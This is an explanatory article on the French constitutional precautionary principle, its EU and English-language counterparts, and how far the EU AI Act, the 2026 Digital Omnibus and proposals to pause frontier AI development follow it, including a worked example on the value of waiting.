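# The French precautionary principle ("principe de précaution") in debates on AI regulation

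## What the principle requires in French law, in EU law and in English usage

In its simplest form, the precautionary principle lets a government act against a possible harm that science can neither confirm nor rule out. According to the European Parliament's *The precautionary principle*, the idea emerged in the 1970s and has since entered environmental treaties, the EU's founding treaties and the law of some member states. Some value it as a protection for health and nature, while others consider it unscientific and an obstacle to progress.

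France gave the precautionary principle constitutional rank in March 2005, as Article 5 of its Charter for the Environment. In debates on AI regulation, *principe de précaution* can mean that legal rule or a political slogan, and many people reason in a precautionary way without naming the principle. The legal rule is narrower and more exact than the slogan, and it differs from both the EU's version and the declarations that English-speaking writers usually have in mind.

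### The wording of Article 5

Article 5 is a single sentence. It applies when damage, though "incertaine en l'état des connaissances scientifiques" (uncertain in the current state of scientific knowledge), could seriously and irreversibly affect the environment. Public authorities must then, within their own areas of responsibility, ensure that the risk is assessed and that provisional and proportionate measures are in place to prevent the damage. In *Des points à préciser*, the medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin reported a complaint that the sentence refers to the principe de précaution as if readers already knew what it was, although the sentence is meant to define it.

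Precaution applies when the damage is uncertain, whereas prevention concerns a risk that is already established. A factory's discharge of a solvent known to poison fish is a matter of prevention, while its discharge of a new compound that a few early studies link to fish deaths is a matter of precaution. Article 3 of the Charter covers prevention separately, requiring every person to prevent the harm they may cause to the environment or, failing that, to limit the consequences.

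The two articles also work differently in court. The Conseil d'État's *Le juge administratif et le droit de l'environnement* (2015), a guide by France's highest administrative court to its own case law, explains that Article 3 takes effect through legislation, with Parliament setting the framework. An administrative judge can test the resulting statute against the Charter only through a reference to the constitutional court. Article 5 needs no implementing statute and directly binds ministers, prefects and mayors, even in decisions outside environmental law, such as those on planning applications.

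The French principle covers only damage that is both grave and irreversible. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, uses the wording "serious or irreversible". The French threshold is therefore higher on paper, since it excludes grave harm that people could later repair.

The harm must also be to the environment, and Article 5 does not mention health. Judges have filled part of this gap by reading it together with Article 1 of the Charter, which protects the right to live in a balanced environment that respects health. In a case on power lines, the Conseil d'État (2013) adopted a formula under which the principle also covers environmental damage that is liable to harm health seriously. The court did not require the harm to health to be irreversible, but that harm must still come through damage to the environment. Whether Article 5 covers AI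 depends largely on how broadly this last requirement can be read.

The duty falls on public authorities. The Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, said in its report on the Charter that they alone are to apply the principle. A company that markets a product whose risks are uncertain does not itself breach Article 5, but the authority that licenses the product may breach it by ignoring a plausible risk.

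The authority must both assess the risk and take measures against it. A ministry does only half of what the article requires if it forbids a product without commissioning research, or if it commissions research but does nothing in the meantime about a plausible, irreversible danger. The measures must be provisional, which makes sense only if research continues and somebody revisits the decision when results come in. They must also be proportionate, going no further than their aim requires.

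### What changed from the Barnier law

The Barnier law of 2 February 1995, named after the environment minister of the time, Michel Barnier, had already brought the principle into French legislation in terms close to those of Rio. Under that law, a lack of certainty must not delay effective and proportionate measures, "à un coût économiquement acceptable" (at an economically acceptable cost), to prevent a risk of grave and irreversible damage to the environment. The wording survives in Article L. 110-1 of the Environment Code. Le Quotidien du Médecin pointed out that Article 5 omits the phrase about cost.

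Two other changes were at least as important as the one to the cost clause, which attracts most attention. The 1995 Barnier law bars officials from citing uncertainty as a reason for delay, while Article 5 of the Charter requires them to act. Article 5 also applies more widely, because the courts had confined the Barnier law to decisions in environmental matters. The Conseil d'État did so in April 2005, in a case involving the telephone company Bouygues Télécom, and it treats the Charter as having widened the principle's scope.

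The case law does not support reading the phrase's omission to mean that French authorities must now take precautions at any price.

### Two French cases

Disputes over mobile phone masts did much to shape the French principle and also gave it a reputation for misuse. The record of a seminar at the Assemblée nationale (2010) includes a remark that people sometimes invoked the principle abusively, with masts as an example.

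In September 2006 the mayor of Saint-Denis, a town north of Paris, banned new mobile phone masts within 100 metres of nurseries, schools, other places that receive minors, and homes for the elderly. The mayor relied partly on the principe de précaution. The ban was to last until the operators and the local federation of communes agreed on a charter. Orange, Bouygues Télécom and SFR challenged it, and the administrative tribunal annulled it in 2007.

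When the case, *Commune de Saint-Denis*, reached the Conseil d'État (2011), the court left the ban annulled because the mayor had no authority to impose it. It did not consider whether masts were dangerous. Parliament had entrusted the siting of masts and protection from their radiation to the minister, the telecoms regulator and the national frequencies agency. These bodies have expertise that a town hall lacks, and they can offer the same protection across the country. A mayor has general powers over public safety and health, but cannot use them to write a competing set of rules. Article 5 does not change this, because it applies to each authority only within that authority's own responsibilities. The court added that even if the national exposure limits took too little account of precaution, mayors would still have no power to correct them.

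A mayor does have power over individual planning applications, but uncertainty alone does not justify refusing one. In a dispute with Orange over a single mast, a lower court had accepted a mayor's refusal because the effects of exposure were uncertain. The Conseil d'État (2012) held that the court should have looked for specific evidence of a risk, even an uncertain one, that could justify the refusal. Nearly any new technology has effects that nobody has fully measured, so if uncertainty were enough, the principle could be used against almost all of them.

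The court set out a full method in April 2013, in the *Stop THT* case (THT stands for *très haute tension*, very high voltage). A minister had declared a 400,000-volt line between the Cotentin peninsula and the department of Mayenne to be of public utility, the formal step that allowed the work to go ahead. An association, several communes and local branches of the Green party asked for the declaration's annulment. According to the Conseil d'État, an authority that faces such a request must proceed as follows:

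1. It looks for specific evidence that lends credence to the hypothesis of a grave and irreversible risk to the environment, or of environmental damage that could gravely harm health.
2. If it finds such evidence, it sees to it that public bodies assess the risk or supervise the assessment.
3. It checks that the precautionary measures are neither insufficient nor excessive, given the plausibility and gravity of the risk and the value of the project.

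A judge reviewing the decision verifies that precaution applies and that a real assessment took place, but intervenes on the choice of measures only if there is a manifest error.

The court agreed with the line's opponents that the risk of childhood leukaemia was plausible enough for Article 5 to apply. Nobody had shown that living near very low-frequency electromagnetic fields causes leukaemia in children, but several studies had found a statistically significant correlation above a field strength of 0.3 to 0.4 microtesla, which corresponds to living within about 100 metres of such a line. The court accepted that the studies had limitations but noted that they agreed with one another. It set aside the other dangers that the opponents alleged, for lack of specific evidence.

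The opponents lost on every other point. They wanted the line postponed or partly buried, but the court found that the existing measures were not manifestly insufficient, and the line went ahead. The impact study had covered the science fully, and the grid company had promised to measure the field and provide medical monitoring once the line was running. The company had informed the public, chosen a route that passed few homes and avoided places housing especially vulnerable people, and promised to buy houses within 100 metres.

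The court also considered cost. To decide whether the line was of public utility, it weighed the benefits for grid stability against the drawbacks, including any risk that remained after precautions, any inconvenience the precautions caused, and their price. So although the Barnier phrase is absent from Article 5, cost still matters through proportionality and the ordinary balancing of a public project. *Stop THT* is imperfect evidence for this, because the opponents also relied on the Environment Code and the court dealt with both texts together. But the method the court laid down does take the project's value into account.

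### The EU version

The EU's principle is based on Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. LSU Law's *The Precautionary Principle* reproduces the relevant paragraph, under which Union environmental policy "shall be based on the precautionary principle" along with prevention and the rule that the polluter should pay. The treaty does not define the principle, and its content comes from the European Commission and the courts.

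The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) is guidance and cannot alter the Treaty, but it remains the fullest official account of the principle. The Commission acknowledged that the Treaty prescribes the principle only for the environment, and argued that its scope in practice is much wider and includes human, animal and plant health. It also wanted to stop governments from using precaution to disguise protectionism, and it rejected the idea that the principle means seeking zero risk.

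Before anyone invokes the principle, somebody must have identified a potentially harmful effect, and scientists must have evaluated it as completely as the data allow without being able to settle the size of the risk. What follows is a political decision about how much risk a society will accept. Doing nothing may be the right answer, and so may paying for research or warning the public. Where authorities do adopt measures, the European Commission expects them to meet five general criteria:

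- **Proportionality**: the measure fits the chosen level of protection. A total ban is sometimes excessive and sometimes the only possible response.
- **Non-discrimination**: comparable situations receive the same treatment unless there are objective grounds for a difference.
- **Consistency**: the measure resembles those already in force in similar fields where the science is complete.
- **Costs and benefits**: the authority compares action with inaction, in the short and the long term, and includes considerations that are not economic.
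- **Review**: the measure lasts while the data remain inconclusive and the risk unacceptable, and new findings can change or end it.

The last criterion clarifies the word "provisional", which Article 5 leaves unexplained. A provisional measure in the Commission's sense depends on the progress of knowledge. It need not have an expiry date, and it may last a long time if knowledge does not progress. The Commission also warned against judging proportionality by immediate effects alone, because some harms surface ten or twenty years after exposure, when it is too late to reduce them.

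*Pfizer* (case T-13/99), decided by the EU's Court of First Instance (now the General Court) on 11 September 2002, was a serious test of the criteria. Farmers had for years added small doses of antibiotics to animal feed to make livestock grow faster. In December 1998 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, withdrew permission for four of these antibiotics, including virginiamycin, which only Pfizer produced. The Council feared that bacteria in animals would become resistant and that the resistance would pass to people, leaving doctors with fewer effective drugs.

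The EU's own scientific advisers opposed the ban on virginiamycin. *The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002) recounts that the Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition had concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had raised the alarm. The committee thought a full risk assessment was impossible until someone had measured how much resistance passed from livestock to humans. Pfizer accused the EU institutions of pursuing zero risk for political reasons.

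The EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban on antibiotic additives. It largely endorsed the principles of the Commission's Communication, according to its press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education as *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002). Earlier judgments on "mad cow" disease had already allowed EU institutions to protect human health without waiting for a danger to become fully apparent. The Court confirmed in *Pfizer* that the precautionary principle applies to health measures within agricultural policy. Under the judgment, authorities may not act on a purely hypothetical risk based on "mere conjecture" that has not been scientifically verified. They must first obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances permit. Elected or politically accountable bodies then decide, and they may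 depart from their advisers' conclusions if they give reasons of a comparable scientific standard.

Segnana considered this division of labour correct, because whether a society should bear an uncertain risk is not a scientific question. He also noted that the Court applied its own conditions somewhat leniently. In the parallel *Alpharma* case, the institutions had banned another antibiotic, bacitracin zinc, without consulting the committee about it, and the Court accepted that they could rely on what they knew of related drugs. EU law therefore sets a scientific threshold, but a determined legislature can meet it with incomplete evidence.

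The courts in *Pfizer* and *Stop THT* required much the same quality of evidence, which was some scientific support, short of proof. Pfizer complained that the authorities had done too much, and the Court held that they were entitled to act. It does not follow that the EU would have broken the law by leaving virginiamycin on the market. In *Stop THT*, opponents of the power line argued that the authorities should have done more, a complaint that French judges must hear because Article 5 imposes a duty to act.

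### The weak and the strong version in English

English-speaking writers use "precautionary principle" for rules that differ more from one another than the French and EU texts do. Janssen and van Asselt, who study how the European courts handle the principle, note that it has no single, clear and universally accepted definition. Most of the confusion arises because two versions share the name.

Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration is the usual example of the weak version. Where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. A government may still reject a measure because it costs too much or would not work, but not merely because the science is incomplete.

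The strong version goes back to a meeting in January 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Racine, Wisconsin. The American Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) and its partners invited the 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and treaty negotiators who attended from the United States, Canada and Europe. The participants agreed that when an activity "raises threats of harm" to health or the environment, people should take precautionary measures even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and that the proponent of the activity should bear the burden of proof (SEHN, *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle*, 1998). The organisers added that those responsible for an activity "must vouch for its harmlessness".

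Unlike Rio, the Wingspread statement does not require the harm to be serious or the measures to be cost-effective. It covers companies, communities and individuals as well as states, in all human endeavours. The important difference is the burden of proof. On the strong reading, an activity must wait until its promoter has shown it to be safe. Since no one can prove the complete absence of danger, applying this literally could delay almost any activity. The participants used milder language, calling for an open, democratic process that examines the full range of alternatives, including doing nothing.

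Article 5 is more demanding than Rio because it requires authorities to investigate and take measures, whereas Rio only prevents them from using scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay. But it is much weaker than the strong version of the principle, because it places no burden of proof on the promoter and applies only when there is specific evidence of a grave danger. A general ban on technologies with uncertain effects would fail in most cases for lack of such evidence, and would be neither provisional nor proportionate. A temporary ban on one technology could be lawful if the danger were plausible and no milder measure would be enough.

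Some European laws do work as the strong version prescribes. Manufacturers may not sell medicines, pesticides or food additives until they have produced evidence that the products are safe enough. The European Commission describes this as one way of applying precaution, in which legislators have deliberately reversed the burden of proof for products they consider hazardous from the outset. It refused to make the reversal a general rule and left it to be decided case by case. Neither Article 5 nor Article 191 requires developers to prove a product safe before releasing it, so that duty has to come from a specific law.

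## Whether the principle applies to AI, and how far the EU AI Act follows it

Article 5 of France's Charter for the Environment does not exclude any technology, so it can apply to AI, but only where AI may damage the environment. It therefore applies more easily to data centres than to the AI models they run.

### The reach of Article 5

A prefect might have to decide whether to authorise a data centre that would draw its cooling water from beneath a protected wetland. Engineers can estimate the site's noise, electricity use and generator exhaust beforehand, so these are matters of prevention. But hydrologists may disagree about whether the pumping would permanently dry out the wetland. If specific evidence supports that fear, the *Stop THT* method requires the prefect to have the risk assessed and adopt a proportionate measure, such as a cap on pumping. Article 5 would not give the prefect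 grounds to examine the capabilities of the AI models run in the data centre.

Article 5 does not directly cover loss of control over an AI system, discrimination by a recruitment tool or an AI-assisted cyberattack, because these harm people, institutions or property rather than the environment. It could still cover some AI harms indirectly, since a cyberattack on a chemical works might poison a river, and a model might help someone build a pathogen that spreads among animals and people. *Stop THT* gives this reading some support, because the court accepted a risk to children from electromagnetic fields around their homes as an environmental matter. Article 5 could not cover discrimination in this way, because a biased refusal of a loan does not harm anyone through the environment.

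A claimant would also have to find a French authority with the power to act. The mayor of Saint-Denis lost because the French Parliament had given the regulation of phone masts to national bodies. For general-purpose AI models, the competent body is the European Commission. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, restates that this competence is exclusive. A French minister who wanted to hold back a model would need a power from another law, because Article 5 of the Charter for the Environment does not create one.

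Pierre-Alain Raphan, a member of the Assemblée nationale, tried to bring AI into the constitution separately. Raphan proposed a constitutional charter of AI and algorithms in January 2020 and filed a bill on their responsible use in June. A week later, Raphan withdrew the bill and replaced it with a version that put AI "au service des objectifs de développement durable" (in the service of the sustainable development goals). The title of the final bill, Raphan's *Proposition de loi constitutionnelle relative à un usage responsable de l'intelligence artificielle* (2020), refers to responsible use and to those goals but not to precaution. The parliamentary file on the bill, the Assemblée nationale's *Intelligence artificielle et développement durable* (2020), lists no step after its filing on 11 June. A constitutional amendment proposed by a deputy needs the agreement of both chambers and then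 a referendum.

The EU's version of the principle extends to AI more readily. Article 191 of the Treaty concerns environmental policy, but the legal scholar Amodio writes in *A Post-Normal Science Framework for Rethinking EU AI Governance* (2025) that the Court of Justice has repeatedly affirmed precaution as a general principle of EU law. The principle has no fixed limit on which technologies it covers, and the courts apply it unevenly. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites *Monsanto* (case C-236/01), in which the Court allowed objective and non-discriminatory restrictions where studies are inconclusive but real harm to public health is likely if the risk materialises. The article argues that the principle would help states defend restrictions on AI products that could cause irreversible damage. As in *Pfizer*, this reasoning permits a government to act but does not oblige it to.

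### The structure of the AI Act

The AI Act never uses the phrase "precautionary principle", but a law can apply a principle without naming it. The Act's legal basis is the EU's powers over the internal market and data protection, not its environmental powers.

The AI Act takes a risk-based approach, defining risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and its severity. It addresses harms to health, safety and fundamental rights. It bans some practices, sets requirements that high-risk systems must meet before they reach the market, requires transparency from others, such as chatbots, and leaves the rest unregulated. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and be built into other products.

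The environment is central to Article 5 of France's Charter for the Environment, but few provisions of the AI Act mention it. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) lists these provisions, which include the Act's statement of purpose, its definition of a serious incident, the voluntary codes of conduct and a review clause. Providers of general-purpose models must also document their models' energy consumption. None of these provisions requires a provider to limit a data centre's effect on a river or a wetland.

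### The bans

Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits, among other practices, social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Teichmann (2025), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, calls these bans a de facto application of the precautionary principle, because lawmakers prohibited the practices before grave harms materialised.

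The bans fit the legal principle loosely, and scientific assessment is the condition they meet least well. Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, objects that the Act lists unacceptable risks without giving criteria for what makes a risk unacceptable. The European Commission admitted when it proposed the law that "robust and representative evidence" of harm from AI was scarce. But lawmakers banned social scoring because they considered it incompatible with human dignity and equality, not because scientists disagreed about its effects, and no later experiment could refute that judgment. The bans are therefore not provisional in the sense of the Commission's 2000 Communication, under which a measure lasts only while the data remain inconclusive.

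The Act's bans better satisfy the principle's condition of proportionality. An employer may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons, for instance, and the ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities applies only where significant harm occurs or is reasonably likely. The bans also meet the condition of review, since the Commission must regularly reconsider the list of banned practices.

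In 2026 the European Parliament and the Council added two bans to the list, on AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and on those that generate child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the new rules by marketing a system meant to produce such material, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards when such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result. Parliament and the Council justified the change by the spread of "nudification" apps, so they were responding to harm that was already happening, which in French terms is prevention rather than precaution.

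### High-risk systems

A system can be high-risk because it is a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment, education, credit scoring, policing, border control and critical infrastructure.

The provider of such a system must identify and reduce its risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, until the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also check the quality of the system's data, keep technical records, make human oversight possible, and ensure suitable levels of accuracy and cybersecurity. Before selling the system, it must assess whether the system meets these rules.

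The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems resemble those for medicines, under which the manufacturer produces the evidence before sale, but they are much weaker. For most uses in Annex III, the provider assesses its own system, and outside bodies are involved mainly in biometrics. A provider may also conclude that a listed system poses no significant risk, in which case the high-risk duties do not apply. It must document that conclusion and register the system, and authorities may ask to see its reasoning.

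Under the AI Act, private parties do most of the scientific assessment, whereas *Stop THT* requires public bodies to carry it out or supervise it. Gasiola and colleagues found no official method for calculating risk in any Commission document, from the 2021 impact assessment to the 2025 guidelines. They warn of "risk hacking", in which a provider chooses the way to measure risk that puts its system in a lower class.

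Proportionality is the strongest feature of this part of the Act, because the duties vary with a system's purpose and risks. The rules are permanent, but the Commission can revise Annex III. It can add a use only if it finds the risk at least as great as that of the uses already listed. Many of the harms, such as bias in hiring, are well documented, so these duties are again closer to prevention than to precaution.

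### General-purpose models with systemic risk

The Act's rules for the most capable models come closest to precaution. Lawmakers added them late, after ChatGPT appeared and despite French resistance in 2023. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reproduces the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread at scale. *Recital 110* gives examples, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, help with biological or chemical weapons, and problems controlling models that do not follow human intent. The Act clearly covers these last dangers, although Article 5 reaches them only indirectly, if at all.

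A model falls into this category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capabilities are hard to measure, a general-purpose model is also presumed to qualify under Article 51 if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two decimal numbers. A computer that performs a billion billion of these steps per second would need about 116 days to reach the threshold.

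Engineers commonly estimate the total by multiplying six operations by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in its training data. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24,

which is just below the threshold.

The provider of a model above the threshold must notify the Commission. According to Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, the provider may then contest the classification by arguing that its model has specific characteristics that make it less dangerous. Carey adds that the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, and can amend the threshold itself.

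Once a model is in the category, its provider must evaluate it, including through adversarial testing, where testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The provider must also reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. According to *Recital 114*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, providers should carry out evaluations in particular before a model first goes on the market. No official has to approve the release, so the Act stops well short of the strong version of the principle.

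The compute threshold does not by itself meet the evidential condition. It measures how much arithmetic went into a model, and a large amount is not the specific evidence of danger that *Stop THT* requires. But the threshold mainly triggers a duty to investigate, and the French method also begins with an assessment, although it requires some evidence beforehand. Testing is much milder than the ban in *Pfizer*, so a crude trigger is easier to defend as proportionate. These rules are also more open to revision than the bans, because providers can contest the classification and the Commission can move the threshold.

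Carey says the Act uses "systemic risk" as a stand-in for uncertainty about what general-purpose models will do, and regards this as a defect. The law leaves companies to decide much of what the term means, and it sorts models into two groups instead of grading them by degree of risk, as a risk-based approach would. The category also applies to models, so a product built on one may escape close oversight unless its use counts as high-risk. The think tank CERRE (2025) criticises the compute thresholds as one-dimensional and as a departure from the original proposal's technology-neutral approach.

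Such a threshold can also miss dangerous models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) examines ESM3, a protein-design model that could make biological weapons easier to develop. Restricting access is a typical safeguard, but ESM3 seems to fall outside the Act's systemic-risk category, partly because the Act is ambiguous and partly because the Commission interprets it narrowly in its guidelines. A precautionary authority would start from the plausible harm, whereas the Act first requires that a model qualify as general-purpose.

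### Whether the Act is precautionary

Teichmann reads the AI Act as an attempt to reconcile precaution with proportionality. On this reading, the bans deal with intolerable risks, and the high-risk rules follow the safety engineering standard that a risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under that standard, a provider must keep reducing a risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Article 9, on risk management, best supports this reading because it requires providers to anticipate misuse and bring the remaining risk down to an acceptable level. However, the Act does not mention the engineering standard or set a numerical threshold for "acceptable" risk.

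Ebers, whose paper acknowledges support from the technology industry association CCIA Europe, accepts risk-based regulation but argues that the Act does not achieve it. One complaint is that the Act addresses harms without weighing them against benefits. Doctors, for example, may have to choose between an opaque diagnostic system and a more transparent but less accurate one. The EU's medical device regulation lets a manufacturer justify a risk by showing that the benefits outweigh it, but Ebers finds it unclear whether the AI Act allows the same.

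Gasiola and colleagues reply that balancing is built into the classification. They argue that the exception for emotion recognition on medical or safety grounds exists because lawmakers weighed a legitimate purpose against the intrusion, and that lawmakers left most systems unregulated where the burden of rules would outweigh their benefits. The two positions are largely compatible. Gasiola and colleagues show that lawmakers weighed benefits when they drew up the categories, but the objection still holds for a provider who must apply Article 9 to a single product, as in the example of the diagnostic system.

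The other complaint is about the evidence behind the Act. Ebers notes that neither the Act nor its accompanying documents explain how lawmakers chose the original areas in Annex III, and that the Commission relied heavily on public consultations with closed questions. Ebers also quotes the legal scholars Grozdanovski and De Cooman, who found regulators "generally disinterested in statistical evidence" about harmful systems. They think the Act rests more on rights than on facts, and its bans and repeated references to fundamental rights support that view. Article 7 does give the Commission criteria for assessing risk before it extends Annex III, but these apply to later additions, not to the original list.

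If the critics are right about the evidence, that makes the Act less precautionary in the legal sense. Under *Pfizer*, authorities may act before a risk is proven, but they need a scientific assessment first. Lawmakers may be justified in banning a practice because it offends human dignity, but in doing so they are not applying the precautionary principle.

Amodio reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the AI Act with environmental law. Environmental law treats uncertainty as a reason to act and as a lasting feature of complex systems, whereas the AI Act relies on risk categories, conformity assessments and standards that industry helps to write, all based on the assumption that experts can know and control the risks. This describes the high-risk rules well but is less convincing for general-purpose models, where the Act imposes duties because nobody can yet say what the models will do.

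### The Digital Omnibus and the current timetable

The Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start. The National Law Review warns companies not to treat it as a general pause. The duties on general-purpose models, which began in August 2025 according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, still apply. So do the transparency duties that the law firm COBALT lists as in force. The table shows the position in December 2026.

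| Part of the AI Act | Starting date | In force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans | 2 February 2025 | Yes |
| Duties on general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 | Yes, though models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
| Transparency duties, such as disclosing chatbots and marking synthetic content | 2 August 2026 | Yes; the extra time to mark output from older systems ended on 2 December 2026 |
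| Bans on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 | No |
| High-risk AI in products under EU safety law | 2 August 2028 | No |

The Omnibus delayed the rules for Annex III by 16 months and those for products by a year. It also narrowed the definition of a safety component and softened the duty to train staff in the use of AI.

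The European Parliament and Council explained the delay by saying that technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up national authorities, which would have made compliance needlessly expensive. The precautionary principle allows lawmakers to consider cost. But the Commission's 2000 Communication describes a review that depends on new scientific findings, and the lawmakers did not say that high-risk systems had proved safer than they had thought.

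The delay also has a lasting effect, because systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later copies of the same model. However, providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that first sells a recruitment tool to private employers in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it unchanged without ever meeting the high-risk requirements.

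## The case for applying precaution to frontier AI

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to look for dangers, but lets them release a model without anyone's approval. Some people consider this too lax for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They want governments to license such models, or to halt their development until researchers understand them better. Most of them make precautionary arguments without naming the principle.

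### Proposals to halt development

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. They called for a ban on developing superintelligence, which the institute defines as AI that can surpass human intelligence across most cognitive domains.

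The prohibition would have no fixed length. It would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers would build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported the project. DDG's *The “Statement on Superintelligence” by the Future of Life Institute (October 2025)* (2025), a commentary by a French law firm, contrasts this with the open letter of March 2023, which asked for a pause of at least six months in training advanced systems.

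The condition about scientific consensus is close to the strong version of the principle. It is stricter in one respect, because a developer would have to convince scientists in general, not just a regulator, that its system was safe. The condition about public support goes beyond safety, since the public could reject a technology that every scientist considered harmless.

The Statement does not mention the precautionary principle, but DDG argues that the word "prohibition" implies a binding legal instrument based on precaution and collective security. The firm also points out that the text does not specify who would decide whether the conditions are met. It thinks a workable ban would need an independent scientific body, either a public consultation or a parliamentary mandate, and controls on the computing power used to train the largest models.

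Such a ban only partly fits the legal principle. It would be provisional in the European Commission's sense to the extent that it depended on scientific progress. But under *Pfizer*, politically accountable bodies make the final decision, not scientists. Under the Statement, a lack of scientific consensus would be enough to keep the ban in place, even if an elected government thought the risk worth taking.

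Pause IA, the French branch of the international PauseAI movement, also wants to suspend development of the most powerful AI. Its *La faisabilité d'une pause* never mentions the principe de précaution and deals mainly with whether a pause could work. It proposes controlling computing power, because few companies make the necessary hardware. ASML is the only producer of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Pause IA describes TSMC as the only company able to manufacture the most advanced chips and Nvidia as the sole designer of the best AI processors. Governments could track these processors much as they track the materials for nuclear weapons.

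Pause IA also cites historical precedents. Under the Montreal Protocol, which banned chlorofluorocarbons, emissions of ozone-depleting substances have fallen by more than 99% since 1986. Human cloning interests the organisation even more, because about 60 countries banned it wholly or partly after a non-binding United Nations declaration. That suggests national laws could together restrain a technology internationally without a treaty.

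These precedents show that states can give up a technology, but countries stood to gain little money or military power by defying the ban on cloning, whereas governments expect a great deal of both from AI. Pause IA answers that AI should be easier to restrain than petrochemicals, for example, because a handful of laboratories develop the systems the group fears and society does not yet depend on those systems.

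*La faisabilité d'une pause* ends by arguing from decision theory that when the stakes are high, even a small chance of success justifies acting. Pause IA uses this argument to recruit people who doubt that a pause is achievable. The same reasoning could support the pause itself, since a small chance of a very large loss can outweigh a likely gain. Taken alone, though, it would justify almost any measure against almost any imaginable catastrophe, and economists have a more disciplined version.

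### The value of waiting

Unlike the campaigners, de Marcellis-Warin, Marty and Warin (2025) explicitly invoke the principe de précaution. *Réglementer l'intelligence artificielle sur la base des risques. Perspectives économiques et éthiques* examines the AI Act using law and economics and an economic interpretation of the principle. The three researchers hypothesize that applying the principle is crucial for anticipating and reducing potential catastrophic risks from AI. They also hypothesize that regulation must stay flexible and combine duties that apply before any harm occurs, such as testing, with remedies that apply afterwards, such as liability.

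Economists treat precaution largely as a question of timing. If a decision can cause irreversible harm, and people will know more about the danger later, delay has a value of its own, called the quasi-option value, because it keeps the choice open. This value disappears if the harm is easy to undo, since people can then try the technology and correct mistakes. The same is true if nobody will learn anything in the meantime, because waiting then only postpones the benefits.

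As an example with invented numbers, suppose a government must decide whether to allow a new AI system now or in a year. Deploying it now brings a gain of 10, and waiting a year reduces the gain to 6. There is a 10% chance that the system is dangerous, in which case deploying it causes an irreversible loss of 100.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 10 − 0.1 × 100 | 0 |
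| Wait, find out whether the system is dangerous, and deploy only if it is safe | 0.9 × 6 | 5.4 |
| Wait, learn nothing and deploy anyway | 6 − 0.1 × 100 | −4 |
| Wait and find out, but a rival deploys and causes the harm regardless | 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 100 | −4.6 |

If the year reveals the truth, waiting is clearly better, even though the system is 90% likely to be safe. The danger could be a good deal less likely and the result would be the same. With a probability *p* of danger, deploying now is worth 10 − 100*p* and waiting is worth 6(1 − *p*). Waiting wins when

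6(1 − *p*) > 10 − 100*p*,

which simplifies to 94*p* > 4, or a probability above about 4.3%.

This result depends on irreversibility. If the government could withdraw a dangerous system quickly enough to limit the loss to 20, deploying now would be worth 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 8, more than the 5.4 from waiting.

Research rarely settles a question within a year. If a year of research has a probability *q* of exposing a danger that exists, and never raises a false alarm, waiting is worth 5.4 − 9.4(1 − *q*), which is positive only if *q* exceeds about 43%. Advocates of a pause therefore need to explain what researchers would learn during it, and how. A ban on development could even slow that research, because some dangers may appear only in the most capable models. Testing models before release, or restricting who may use them, interferes less with research.

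In the third row of the table, the pause ends on schedule although nobody has learned anything. A government free to choose would do better not to deploy at all, which is worth 0, but commercial pressure might make that difficult. The Statement on Superintelligence avoids this problem by making the end of the ban depend on knowledge, but such a ban might never end.

### Whether loss of control is a plausible risk

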